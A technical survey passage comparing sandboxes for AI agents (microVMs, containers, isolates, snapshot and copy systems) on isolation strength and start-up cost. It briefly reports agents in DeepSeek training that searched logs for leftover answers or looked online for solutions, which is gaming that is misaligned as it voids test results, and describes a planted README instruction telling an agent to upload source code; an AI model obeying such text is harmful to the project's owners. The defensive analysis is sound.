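Docker's clone mode partly closes this opening. The agent can read the original project but not change it, so it can't plant scripts there. It works on a private copy inside the microVM, and the user later fetches its changes through Git and decides which to accept. The agent can still read everything in the original project, including password files that Git ignores. For agents it runs in Firecracker, *Tracekit Box* (2026) instead checks each changed file on its way out.

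Open network access is just as serious, according to shayon.dev, because code in a microVM can still send away every secret it can read. Docker sends outgoing connections through a program on the host that checks them against the user's rules. Such controls need testing. When Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outside access, all six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of their software installed the block. They also found that an unrelated program on the same network could run commands in some of the sandboxes, so they now require a separate password for each sandbox.

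Giving each agent its own virtual machine separates the agents but doesn't protect an agent's credentials from other code in the same machine. Maiti's nine agents were set up this way, and an audit found 12 access keys in one machine's shell settings. On that machine and one other, any program could read the file that held the agent's credentials.

Sandboxed code can sometimes use a key that stays on the host. Docker adds model providers' keys to requests outside the microVM, much as Cloudflare's gateway does. But if the user is running a program that manages SSH keys, Docker lets the sandbox contact it by default. Code in the microVM can't copy those keys, but it can use the program to log in to other computers or sign data in the user's name. It is safer for users who don't need this access to turn it off before running unfamiliar code.

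### Running the whole agent or only its code inside

A developer can run the whole agent, including its harness, inside the sandbox, or keep the harness outside and send in only the commands. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes contain the whole agent. Shuru is designed for an agent that runs on the Mac and uses a microVM only for its commands. Amazon's Sandman also keeps the agent outside.

Containing the whole agent protects the host from more kinds of mistake. The harness's file tools run inside the boundary along with its shell commands, so developers don't have to redirect each tool. Docker warns, however, that some tools running as separate servers stay on the host even when the agent is in a microVM.

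The drawback is that the harness shares the sandbox with the code it runs. If that code takes over the sandbox, it can read the agent's conversations, turn off the harness's checks and alter the harness's records. Each sandbox also needs a connection to the model and memory for the harness, and it has to exist before the agent can begin work.

Keeping the harness outside the sandbox makes its keys and records safer and lets it replace a broken sandbox without losing the conversation. However, any tool that the developer forgets to move inside still acts on the host. Every command also has to cross the sandbox boundary, which adds delay. Yan and colleagues measured this delay with a command that did nothing. It took 2 milliseconds in Sandman, 14 in agent-sandbox and 204 in OpenSandbox. Over 40 steps, that would add up to 0.08 seconds for Sandman and about 8 seconds for OpenSandbox. The choice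 of software for delivering commands can therefore add more time than booting a microVM.

A sandbox still holds its memory while the model generates its next action, even when the harness runs outside the sandbox. In the training runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action.

Developers can also separate the agent from the program that enforces its limits. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes run the agent inside a microVM and keep the network controls and model keys on the host, so code that takes over the whole microVM still can't rewrite those controls.

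Abdollahi and colleagues go further by putting the controls in a second virtual machine, using hardware that protects both machines from the host as well. All the agent's file and network requests pass through the second machine, which checks and records them. In their tests on a small development board, this reduced file performance by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. They expect little effect on typical agent tasks. That is plausible for an agent that mostly exchanges text with a model, but downloading large datasets or container images would take noticeably longer.

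## Snapshots, warm pools and reuse

A sandbox with a strong boundary can start quickly if the operator does the slow setup in advance. The operator can keep a warm pool of sandboxes that have already started, or save a snapshot of a sandbox's state and start new sandboxes from it. Operators can also hand a used sandbox to the next session. Preparing sandboxes early uses memory and processor time, but it weakens isolation only if sessions share something that one of them can change or that should have been private.

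### Why loading packages can take longer than booting

Sivaraman and colleagues measured a container start of 17.4 seconds, but isolation accounted for little of it. Most of the time was spent downloading packages over a 1 Gbit/s connection and unpacking them. The image held pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, Python packages for data analysis, machine learning and language processing. Starting the container and importing the packages took only 2.1 seconds, so even with an instant start the agent would have waited more than 15 seconds.

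Some services avoid the download by giving every user one large image with common packages already installed. Python still has to import each package, which means loading its code and running its set-up. Importing one of the three packages from such an image took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds. Python spent more than half of that time compiling the package's code, and compiling it in advance cut the import to between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot in which the package was already imported took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

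Operators can't always prepare the right packages before a task starts, because an agent decides what it needs as it works. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code over several turns. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. One agent began by classifying product reviews as positive or negative, then needed other packages to plot the reviews and find their topics.

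### How Readie chooses a snapshot

Sivaraman and colleagues built Readie, which keeps a small set of snapshots on the host. Each is a gVisor container in which Python has already imported certain packages. When a script arrives, Readie finds the packages the script imports, chooses the snapshot that should be ready soonest and starts a new container from it. Python imports any missing packages from disk and runs the script. Readie then destroys the container unless the session needs it again.

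Readie estimates the start-up time with this formula:

T(r, c) = t_base + α × (memory of the packages in c) + (import time of the packages that r needs and c lacks)

Here r is the request and c is the snapshot. The constant t_base is the time to create any sandbox, and α is the time to restore each megabyte of memory. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 different snapshots and found that t_base was 0.32 seconds and α was 0.0031 seconds per megabyte.

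If a 100-megabyte snapshot contains everything a script needs, the script waits 0.32 + 100 × 0.0031 = 0.63 seconds. A 1,000-megabyte snapshot would take about 3.4 seconds, even for a script that needed only one small package. A single snapshot with every package would therefore slow down most requests.

The choice is harder when no snapshot fits exactly. One request in the paper needs PyTorch and four data-analysis packages. A snapshot with the four packages restores in 0.44 seconds, but importing PyTorch takes another 14.8, about 15.2 seconds in total. A larger snapshot with PyTorch restores in 0.86 seconds and leaves 13.6 seconds of imports, about 14.5 in total. Readie chooses the larger one, although it saves less than a second. By the formula, a snapshot with the contents of both would be ready in about one second, so adding that snapshot would save far more time here than choosing the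 better of the existing two.

Readie chooses that set using 15,299 scripts, some public and some written by language models. Starting with no snapshots, it repeatedly adds the one that would save the most time across all the scripts, until it runs out of storage or no other snapshot would save time. This method doesn't guarantee the best set, but a slower search improved the total time on the planning scripts by at most 7%.

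### What the Readie tests measured

Sivaraman and colleagues ran 1,535 other data-science scripts with four methods, allowing each 15 gigabytes of storage. The table shows averages per script, calculated from their totals.

| Method | Start-up | Start-up and execution |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages on request | 17.1 s | 23.1 s |
| One large image | 4.9 s | 11.1 s |
| A separate snapshot for each set of packages | 2.3 s | 9.1 s |
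| Readie, with 33 shared snapshots | 0.8 s | 6.9 s |

Readie started sandboxes 3 to 22 times faster than the other methods and reduced total time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. The factor of 22 applies only to operators who install packages on request. Operators who already use a large image should expect start-up to be about six times faster.

Separate snapshots started more slowly than Readie's mainly because most of them didn't fit on the machine and had to come from remote storage. When Sivaraman and colleagues removed the storage limit, separate snapshots started at almost the same speed as Readie's but took up 279 gigabytes, about 14 times as much space.

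Readie's average start-up time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds on a set of scripts generated without knowledge of the ones it had planned for, and one script in 20 took more than 7 seconds. That was still faster than the other methods, but an operator whose users need unusual packages should base the planning on those users' own scripts.

The benefit to a working agent may be modest. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for 1,084 data-analysis tasks and replayed it in Readie and in the sandboxes supplied with the tasks. Readie reduced the total time from 4.40 to 3.35 hours, or by about 3.5 seconds per task. The replay left out the time the model took, so the agents' tasks would have sped up by less than the reported factor of 1.3. But on the set with the shortest scripts, the code finished 13 times faster.

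### Keeping sandboxes ready

A warm pool avoids even the time needed to restore a snapshot. Kubernetes (2026), the project behind widely used software for running containers across many machines, reports that starting a new pod (one or more containers managed together) adds about a second. Its agent sandbox software can avoid this delay by keeping started pods ready and assigning one on request.

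Starting a sandbox early doesn't weaken its boundary as long as only one session ever uses it, but waiting sandboxes take up capacity. In Amazon's Sandman service, a warm pool cut the median wait for a grading sandbox, where tests judge an agent's finished work, from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. Yan and colleagues report that the pool also raised the processor time reserved for grading to 2.46 times the original amount.

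Pools work best when many sessions need the same image. Each of Amazon's training runs used 24 to 88 images, and a sandbox started from one image can't serve a request for another. At Sandman's usual size of 8 gibibytes per sandbox, keeping one ready for each of 88 images would take up 704 gibibytes of memory. Sandman therefore creates sandboxes on demand by default. The trainer can also work on finished attempts while other agents wait, so a shorter wait doesn't always make training faster.

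A ready sandbox can still be slow to reach. Sandman originally gave each agent slot a separate network address that the cluster had to set up, and the first command on a warm sandbox took a median of 2.3 seconds to succeed. When Yan and colleagues let agents connect directly to the sandbox, the median fell to 0.05 seconds.

*SpecBox* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, predicting which sandbox an agent will need and starting it while the model is still generating its reply. Even the 2.4-second Firecracker start that Moore and Zenla measured could finish during a three-second reply. If the prediction is wrong, the sandbox is wasted. Starting early also removes only the start-up delay, and *SpecBox* notes that the agent may still have to wait for large files to arrive or for a tool to repeat work it has already done.

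### Saving a sandbox in the middle of a task

Some agents need many copies of a sandbox that already contains unfinished work. In tree search, an agent tries several next steps, tests the results and returns to whichever earlier point looks most promising. In many training runs, a model repeatedly attempts the same task from the same starting point. A copy-on-write workspace can restore the files, but programs still running would hold state from the abandoned attempt in memory. The harness would have to restart them and repeat the earlier commands.

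Virtual machine snapshots save the programs and files together, but they can be slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured two sandbox products built on virtual machines. E2B took about 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, while CubeSandbox took about 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Both products save only the memory that has changed, but they still have to pause or resume a whole machine. In the test searches, each step changed on average only about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its file data.

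DeltaBox copies the agent's process inside a virtual machine that keeps running:

1. The agent finishes an action and asks the model what to do next. While it waits, DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of its process. The two share memory until the working process changes something.
2. DeltaBox makes the current layer of changed files read-only and adds an empty layer for new changes.
3. In the background, it also saves the process to disk in case it later has to delete the frozen copy to free memory.
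4. To go back, DeltaBox stops the working process, switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

Saving a snapshot takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, but this doesn't delay the agent because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen copy and 9.29 milliseconds from disk.

An average search in the tests saved its state 26 times and restored an earlier state 28 times. At the measured speeds, this would add about 40 seconds with either E2B or CubeSandbox and about 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox. When Dong and colleagues replayed whole searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox. They ran a fairly small model on their own GPUs, and a slower model would reduce all these shares. An agent that works through a task without going back would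 gain almost nothing from faster saving and restoring.

For training, DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies from one frozen process in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. In a test that included checking each copy's memory, it finished 10 to 25 times faster than E2B and CubeSandbox. Dong and colleagues calculate that with 16 or 64 copies, the graphics processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, compared with 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. The calculation is for training that pauses until every sandbox is ready. Many systems avoid the pause by letting the model learn from slightly outdated attempts.

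The frozen copies take up memory. Without limits, a search's memory use grew almost fivefold within 28 saved states. DeltaBox can avoid saving a copy for steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the steps in one test, and repeat those steps if the agent returns to that point. The fast method also works only if the process has a single thread when DeltaBox copies it. Agents running more than one thread at that moment have to use the slower copy on disk.

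### Copying desktops and chip-design tools

When an agent operates a desktop, there is more to copy, including open windows, browser tabs and the programs that draw the screen. TClone runs all of these inside one container. To copy the desktop, it briefly freezes the container, rebuilds its processes in a new one and lets both share memory until either changes it. The new desktop can start work before TClone has saved anything to disk.

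Huang and colleagues compared TClone with full virtual machines and with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves and restores running processes. TClone copied desktops up to 4.9 times faster than virtual machines and 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks, including time spent waiting for GPT-5.5, finished up to 1.9 times faster than with virtual machines and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. With 16 copies running, TClone took about 10 seconds and CRIU more than 50. Ten seconds is too long to wait before every mouse click, but it may be acceptable if each copy then works for several minutes.

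TimeTravelContainer copies whole containers for tools that load a lot of data. Guo and colleagues tested it with chip-design software. Saving a session and loading it into a new program took 86.5 seconds for one chip and 185.7 for a larger one, while TimeTravelContainer copied the sessions in 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. Six copies of the smaller session used 12.2 gigabytes after some editing, compared with 27.9 for separate sessions.

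These savings make some searches practical that otherwise wouldn't be. In another test, an agent's tool checked ten sets of proposed repairs to a chip layout. Starting the checking program from scratch for each repair took 23.7 hours in total, while copying a program that was already running took 2.5 hours. On seven small layouts, copying made the work only about twice as fast. The tests replayed recorded work and left out the model's time.

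TimeTravelContainer can also free memory while an agent waits for its model. It writes a paused copy's private data to disk and keeps in memory only what other copies still share. When the copy resumes, its programs start at once, and TimeTravelContainer loads the data as they need it.

### Read-only and live sharing

Two sandboxes can safely share a file or a piece of memory if neither can change it and it contains nothing private. In Readie, for example, all sandboxes read the same package image, and each keeps its changes in its own memory. Readie makes its snapshots before any user's code has run, so they contain no user data. Sivaraman and colleagues contrast this with systems in which requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them.

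Preloaded packages can still change how a program behaves. Some packages modify others when Python imports them, so a script may run with modified packages even if it never imports the ones that changed them. Readie's operator can leave such packages out of the snapshots and import them only when a script uses them.

DeltaBox gives each copy its own process and its own layer of file changes, but all copies run on the same guest kernel, send network requests through the same program and see the same files outside the project folder. Code that took control of the kernel could reach every copy. DeltaBox gains some of its speed by separating copies less strongly than E2B and CubeSandbox, which usually give each copy its own virtual machine. TimeTravelContainer's copies also depend on one shared program and one pool of memory.

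Sharing live components is reasonable for several attempts at one user's task, since the attempts already have the same data, but it isolates customers from each other poorly. An operator could give each customer a separate virtual machine and let DeltaBox make copies only within it, which would keep the stronger boundary between customers, where it matters most.

A copied desktop also inherits the user's credentials, such as browser logins and SSH keys. TClone closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy, so that two desktops don't both try to use the same connection. The copy could still reconnect with the inherited credentials. Huang and colleagues therefore restrict each copy to the files and system calls that its applications needed when a person operated them. This works for many ordinary applications, but agents also run scripts that people don't, and tasks such as installing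 software need separate rules.

### What one session leaves for the next

Reusing a sandbox saves the time of creating a new one, but whatever one session leaves behind may be exposed to the next. Monty's pool limits how long this risk lasts by replacing each worker after a set number of sessions, 1,000 by default. Pydantic advises setting the number to 1 when callers don't trust each other. Pydantic's *Pools* also describes an option that keeps extra workers ready and replaces each one in the background as a session takes it.

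The safer setting should add very little time. Even if every new worker took the 4.5 milliseconds that Pydantic measured with pool creation included, 40 sessions would add only 0.18 seconds. The default is reasonable for one person's agent, but a service with many customers has little reason to keep it.

Larger sandboxes are harder to clean. Yan and colleagues found that Git's `reset` and `clean` commands, which restore a project's files, weren't enough to reset a coding sandbox, because grading runs could also change installed packages, home folders, system settings and running processes. Any of these changes could affect the next test. In training, the test result becomes the model's reward, so a leftover change could reinforce a wrong answer.

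Sandman gives each grading run a new sandbox by default. If an operator turns on reuse, Sandman records the original state of everything graders were seen to change. After each run, it restores that state or deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times and retires it sooner if its verdict contradicts an earlier one. These precautions still miss changes to anything Sandman didn't record.

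Restoring a clean snapshot avoids having to list every possible change. DeltaBox can save the sandbox before running tests and restore it after collecting the result, which removes temporary files and undoes changes to the program's memory. But its snapshots cover only the project folder and the agent's processes, so a test that altered something elsewhere in the virtual machine could still affect later work.

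### Duplicated secrets and random numbers

Copies of a snapshot all begin with the same memory. If a program creates a password or an identifier before the operator takes the snapshot, every copy will have it, which can be a problem even if the copies never exchange data. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) described this problem when cloud services were starting to use snapshots to speed up short programs.

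Sandboxes restored from the same snapshot can also produce the same "random" numbers. A program usually gets these from a generator that calculates each number from its internal state, and each copy can start with the same state. Two customers' sandboxes might then create identical access keys, or one customer might be able to predict another's. Python's `random` module sets its starting state when a program imports it, so a snapshot taken after the import can cause repeats unless something resets the generator in each copy.

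Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers to create identifiers, keys and random values after a microVM starts. Its *Working with snapshots* describes a hook that runs at that point and lets a program replace anything that should be unique. AWS also recommends random number generators that draw on the operating system's source of randomness, and supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works safely with snapshots.

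Programs need a way to detect that they are running in a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever someone copies a virtual machine or returns it to an earlier state. This helps only if software inside the machine checks for the change, then resets its random number generators and replaces its own identifiers. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that applications' random number libraries may remain vulnerable even when the system has a good source of randomness.

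Operating systems normally place programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes many flaws harder to exploit. Snapshots can weaken this defence because copies of one snapshot may all have the same memory layout. An attacker who learned the layout in one copy could then use it against the others. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* suggests making a new snapshot from time to time, which limits how long a discovered layout stays useful. Copies made from the same snapshot would still share a layout.

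Stored snapshots also need protection from tampering. A harness can save a paused Monty program and resume it later, but Monty doesn't check who produced the saved data. Pydantic warns that an altered snapshot may crash the worker or give wrong results, and that a restored program can call host functions through the harness. A checksum stored beside the snapshot doesn't solve this, because an attacker who could change the snapshot could also change the checksum. Developers who can't trust the storage should sign each snapshot and check the signature before loading it.

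## Which agent work suits which arrangement

A developer can usually find the lightest adequate sandbox by asking four questions about the work:

- Does it need real programs or packages? Monty, isolates and simulated shells can't run a compiler or a project's test suite. Work that needs them has to run in real processes, under operating-system rules or in a container, gVisor or a virtual machine.
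- Who could have influenced the code? Anyone who wrote a document the agent reads or a package it installs may have done so. On a shared service, a hostile customer can write the code outright.
- What data and credentials are within reach? These include whatever the code may use while the boundary holds, and whatever it would find next to the sandbox if the boundary failed.
- How often does the harness create a sandbox? A two-second start hardly matters once a day, but it adds 80 seconds to a task that repeats it at each of 40 steps.

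| Work | Lightest adequate arrangement | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs that chain tool calls | An interpreter in a worker process, or an isolate | Customers who might attack each other, or a missing package |
| Searching and editing documents | A simulated shell with files in memory or an overlay | A step that needs a real program, such as a document converter |
| Data analysis with packages | A container with the packages installed and the network off | Hostile customers, or data too large to move |
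| Building and testing on a developer's machine | Operating-system rules and a copy-on-write workspace | Unfamiliar code, or an agent working unattended |
| Building and testing for many customers | A microVM or gVisor sandbox for each customer | A separate machine for each customer, where containers are enough |
| Long-lived projects | A persistent microVM for each project | A snapshot that restores the project's tools in seconds |
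| Desktop control | A microVM with its own accounts | A task that needs only a web browser |
| Mass training runs | Containers grouped inside virtual machines | Tasks in which the model practises attacks |

### Chaining tool calls

An agent may write a new tool-calling program at every step, and such programs rarely need anything from Linux. A Monty worker or an isolate starts in milliseconds and by default gives the code access to almost nothing it could misuse. The developer's main job is to limit what the host functions can do.

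Prefect's FastMCP, software for connecting models to tools, uses Monty by default for this work. Its CodeMode feature lets the model look up the tools it needs, write one script that calls them and receive only the final answer. The FastMCP documentation tells developers never to run the model's code with plain `exec` and recommends Monty for production.

Hugging Face also runs model-written code in Monty. Its instructions to the model, which evalstate published in *hf-hub-query / _monty_codegen_shared.md*, forbid imports, list helper functions and limit the total number of outside calls. Telling the model about Monty's gaps in advance should prevent some failed attempts.

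Zite, whose customers build business apps by chatting with a model, uses Cloudflare's isolates. Each automation runs in its own Dynamic Worker and can reach only the services it needs. Varda and colleagues quote Zite's chief technology officer, who says the company handles millions of execution requests a day and found Dynamic Workers faster than the other platforms it tested. This is a customer's endorsement in Cloudflare's own announcement, and it includes no timings. It is reasonable evidence that isolates can handle the volume, but not that they protect Zite's customers from each other.

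Such volumes can rule out some hosted services. A million runs a day is about 12 a second, but Pydantic limits Free and Pro customers to 300 new sessions every five minutes, or one a second. A thousand runs cost $0.10 on Pydantic's Pro plan, on top of the monthly fee. A thousand different Dynamic Workers cost $2 at the price Cloudflare listed in March, before charges for processor time.

### Documents and data

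A simulated shell is enough for searching and editing documents. The safest version copies only the necessary documents into memory, but an overlay will do if the agent has to read a real folder. Vercel's *In-Memory Implementation*, a lesson in building an agent, uses just-bash with an overlay to let an agent explore a project without risking the files. The agent can still read any passwords in the folder through the overlay, so the developer should leave those out if the agent can send messages or contact websites.

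Data analysis usually needs packages such as pandas, which a container can run but Monty cannot. Cloudflare's Linux sandboxes can also keep a Python session open between commands. In Cloudflare's example, an agent loads a sales file in one step and calculates each region's average profit margin in the next, without reloading the file. For small calculations, *Code Mode Backends*, from the documentation of the open-source project toolplane, favours Pyodide and keeps containers for packages that need a full Python.

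The size of the data can matter more than the sandbox's start time. Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare* lists memory limits of 128 megabytes for isolates and up to 12 gigabytes for Linux sandboxes, so an isolate could not load a 5-gigabyte table at once. Sending that table to a remote sandbox over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take at least 40 seconds. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, a buyer's guide by manveerc (2026), therefore recommends running the sandbox close to large data.

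### Building and testing code

On a developer's own machine, an agent needs the compilers and packages the developer has already installed, and it may run dozens of commands in a task. Seatbelt or bubblewrap can restrict each command with little delay, while a copy-on-write workspace protects the original files. Anthropic considers its sandbox runtime, which uses these tools, a significant improvement for many individual developers and automated builds. The default rules often leave keys and passwords readable, so the developer should also block access to them.

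That arrangement is less suitable for a stranger's project, because its build scripts could attack the kernel as soon as the agent runs them. Leaving an agent to work overnight is also riskier, because nobody will notice if it starts doing something odd. In both cases, a microVM such as SideKernel or Docker Sandboxes is worth a few seconds' wait.

A service that builds code for many customers should assume that some of them are hostile, so each customer needs a separate kernel, from either a microVM or gVisor. Operators should time their own builds before choosing, because Anthropic warns that gVisor can be 10 to 200 times slower at work that constantly opens and closes files. If every customer already has a separate virtual machine, ordinary containers inside it are enough to keep that customer's tasks apart.

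Figma Make, a service that turns people's ideas into working software, uses Cloudflare Containers to run code written by both agents and users. Lumenize classes Cloudflare Containers as a Linux virtual machine, despite the name, with a cold start of 2 to 3 seconds. Figma's choice is therefore not evidence that containers sharing one kernel can safely separate customers.

### Projects that last for weeks

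A disposable sandbox is inconvenient when someone returns to the same project every day. In *Code And Let Live*, Kurt Mackey, chief executive of the hosting company Fly.io, argues that agents should have computers that keep their files. An agent then doesn't have to reinstall a project's packages before each change and can save data in an ordinary file instead of an outside database.

Fly.io sells persistent microVMs called Sprites, which sleep when idle and keep their disks. Mackey says a Sprite takes one or two seconds to create and about one second to return to a saved state. Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* gives a wider range of 1 to 12 seconds for a Sprite to come online. Even 12 seconds is short compared with the time it takes to reinstall a large project.

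Mackey also estimates that 99% of agent runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes. If so, persistence is useful mainly for projects that people come back to. One of his examples is an app for managing his children's devices, which he built with Claude and had kept running on a Sprite for a month. He says a Sprite would not suit an app with millions of users.

Malware also stays on a persistent disk between sessions, so a malicious package installed on Monday could steal a key that the user adds on Friday. Users should therefore give each project its own microVM, keep keys outside it and save a clean state before running unfamiliar code. If a snapshot can restore the project's tools in two seconds, starting a new sandbox for each session is nearly as convenient as keeping the disk, and less carries over from one session to the next.

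### Desktops and training runs

An agent that controls a desktop needs a graphical interface, a browser and often several other applications. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, recommends microVMs for this work and full virtual machines for Android or demanding graphics. A virtual machine protects the host but not the accounts logged in on the desktop, so the agent should have its own accounts with few permissions. If the task involves only websites, a separate browser is lighter and exposes less.

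Training creates far more sandboxes than any other work. One unit of DeepSeek's system has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. At peak, it runs about 380,000 at once and creates more than 5,000 a second. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training the model raised demand to millions of simultaneous sandboxes.

At this scale, the number of sandboxes that one machine can run can determine which kind to use. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At those densities, 380,000 containers would need about 119 machines, and 380,000 microVMs would need about 475, three times as many as the unit has. The system ran stably at these densities, but they are not hard limits. DeepSeek uses both kinds of sandbox.

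DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so code that escapes a container still has to get out of the virtual machine. The virtual machines also limit the damage from accidents. In one case, an agent's ordinary file search triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In another, an agent on a security exercise ran its attack in its own container instead of on the target, with a similar result. Each crash would stop every container on that kernel but not affect the rest of the server.

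Another of DeepSeek's problems was that some agents searched the system's logs for leftover answers or looked online for existing solutions, which would have made their test results meaningless. A stronger boundary would not have solved this. DeepSeek responded with rules on which files and websites each task could use.

### The dispute over full sandboxes

When Pydantic launched Monty, it argued that "you probably don't need a full sandbox". A developer who starts with a whole computer and removes the dangerous parts may overlook one, whereas Monty starts with nothing. Pydantic also says that most code agents write is short and calls only a few tools.

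Huici argues in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* that only a virtual machine properly isolates customers who don't trust each other. He puts the amount of code each boundary depends on at about 250,000 lines for a virtual machine, 40 million for a container and 47 million for an isolate. A flaw anywhere in that code could let an attacker out. Huici also reports that by mid-2026 attackers were exploiting a full-escape flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers.

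Each side sells what it recommends. Pydantic sells a hosted version of Monty. Huici is co-founder and chief executive of Unikraft, which sells a microVM platform, and Fly.io sells persistent microVMs. But Pydantic also plans to sell full Python sandboxes, starting with those of the hosting company Modal, so the two sides are less divided commercially than in their arguments.

Cloudflare's *Building the agentic cloud* (2026) says that some agents need a full operating system but most need something lightweight. Cloudflare sells both isolates and full Linux sandboxes, so it has less reason to favor either than a company that sells only one.

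Pydantic's argument is convincing for chaining tool calls, and simulated shells apply the same idea to documents. Pydantic acknowledges that the argument doesn't extend to most of the other work in the table. On its product page, it recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that run build tools or install packages, and a virtual machine for training that needs a whole computer for each attempt. Whether "most" agents can do without a full sandbox depends on how often they do each kind of work, and neither Pydantic nor Cloudflare gives a count.

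A developer can also create a microVM with no network, shared folders or keys, then add what the task needs. The code inside would still have a whole Linux system, but there would be very little for it to steal.

Huici's argument is strongest for services that build code for many customers. His line counts are rough, as he says, and they exaggerate the difference between containers and virtual machines. The figure for containers covers the whole Linux source code, including drivers that a particular server never loads. The figure for virtual machines covers KVM but leaves out the rest of the host's kernel and the program that provides the virtual devices. A fairer count would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

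Huici goes too far in extending his conclusion to "frankly any workload". There are no other customers to protect on a developer's laptop, and a virtual machine would not stop the hijacked wedding agent from emailing the vendor.

The two sides really disagree about services like Zite, where many customers run short programs on shared machines. Isolates start with little overhead, but V8's bugs and the token leak between Workers are reasons to doubt their isolation. Huici replies that virtual machines can be fast too. In 2017, his team's prototype started a minimal virtual machine in about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for Docker. A virtual machine that small wouldn't contain a normal set of Linux tools, but it might have room for an interpreter.

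For sensitive data, the best arrangement is probably to run isolates inside virtual machines. According to Huici, an isolate inside a customer's own virtual machine is as well separated from other customers as the virtual machine itself. The operator could keep one virtual machine for each active customer and start a new interpreter in it for each program. This uses more memory than putting thousands of customers in one process. Sharing a process may be acceptable for programs that handle only public data.

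### Moving to a stronger sandbox during a task

An agent can also start in a light environment and move to a stronger one when it needs to. *Project Think* (Pai and Reznykova) describes an "execution ladder" in Cloudflare's experimental agent software. The ladder begins with a virtual workspace for files, then adds an isolate, downloaded JavaScript packages, a browser and a full Linux sandbox. The agent should be useful with the workspace alone, and the developer decides which other levels to make available.

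Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. It takes 40 steps, with three seconds of model time at each, and needs real programs only for the second half. The example uses Cloudflare's start-up times and the 40 milliseconds per command that Pydantic measured at Daytona:

1. The harness copies the project, without its password files, into a simulated shell. The agent spends 20 steps searching the code and editing three files. The shell adds almost no time.
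2. The agent asks to run the tests, and the harness creates a microVM. Cloudflare took 30 seconds to start a sandbox, download the JavaScript library axios and install its packages, but only 2 seconds to restore all this from a backup.
3. The harness copies the three edited files into the microVM, which adds about 0.12 seconds.
4. The agent spends 20 steps running tests and correcting its work. Sending the commands adds 0.8 seconds. If the tests would take 30 seconds in Docker and slow down as much as the Linux build did in Kata, they would take another 18 to 36 seconds.
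5. The harness saves a list of the changes, which takes about 0.04 seconds, and stops the microVM. The user reviews the saved changes, perhaps for a minute, and the harness applies exactly those changes to the real project.

The sandboxes add about 3 seconds with a backup and 31 without one, not counting the slower tests and the review. Using the microVM from the start would add about 3.6 seconds with a backup, so moving between environments saves less than a second on this task. But if eight tasks in ten involve only searching and editing, the operator creates two microVMs instead of ten and needs much less memory. The harness could also start restoring the microVM when the agent first edits code, so that the two-second restore happens while the model is replying.

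### What can go wrong at the handover

When an agent moves from the simulated shell to a microVM, its conversation moves too, including any planted instructions. For example, a project's README might contain an instruction to upload the source code to an outside server. The agent can't obey in the simulated shell, which has no network access, but the instruction stays in the conversation, and the microVM may have a network connection for installing packages. The harness should therefore set the microVM's permissions as if someone had already hijacked the agent, in this case by allowing connections only to an approved package server and providing no keys.

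The agent may also bring wrong conclusions from the simulated shell. Vercel shows how to switch an agent between just-bash and a real shell with a single setting, but warns that the simulated `grep` doesn't always behave like the real one and that developers should expect to fix one or two tools after the switch. An agent that missed a file in the simulated shell might base its repair on that mistake. Repeating the important searches in the microVM adds only 40 milliseconds each, plus a model call if the agent has to request them.

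Copying the work back is also risky, because the tests may have run hostile code that altered other files. The harness should compare the result with the original project rather than rely on the agent's account of what it changed. It should also reject links that lead outside the project and flag build scripts and settings for the user. It should save the changes before the user reviews them, because a program still running in the microVM could otherwise alter a file after the user had approved it.

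Cloudflare's Linux sandbox automatically copies changes to and from the virtual workspace, so a file altered during the tests can reach the workspace before anyone has seen it. A developer using this design should put the review between the workspace and the real project.

Some services let the agent decide when to move. *Your Agent Speaks MCP. Give It a Computer*, from Fly.io, describes agents that create a Sprite in the middle of a task, for example to update a project's packages and test the result. Fly.io's default limit of five Sprites per agent restricts how many machines a hijacked agent could create, but each machine still needs its own restrictions on data and network access.

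Moving between environments also demands more of the model. Anthropic says that deciding where to send each piece of work is harder than using a single shell, and that its earlier models couldn't do it.

### One strong sandbox for everything

The alternative is to run the agent in a microVM from start to finish. Anthropic's hosted service began with a similar design, which kept the harness, the agent's code and the session record in one container. The agent could edit files directly, and Anthropic's engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services.

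This simple arrangement is most useful when nearly every task runs real programs and one user owns everything in the sandbox. In the 40-step example, it adds less than a second. The agent always uses the real `grep`, and the harness doesn't have to keep two copies of the project in sync. A small team also has only one set of rules to test, which helps security because configuration mistakes often weaken a boundary.

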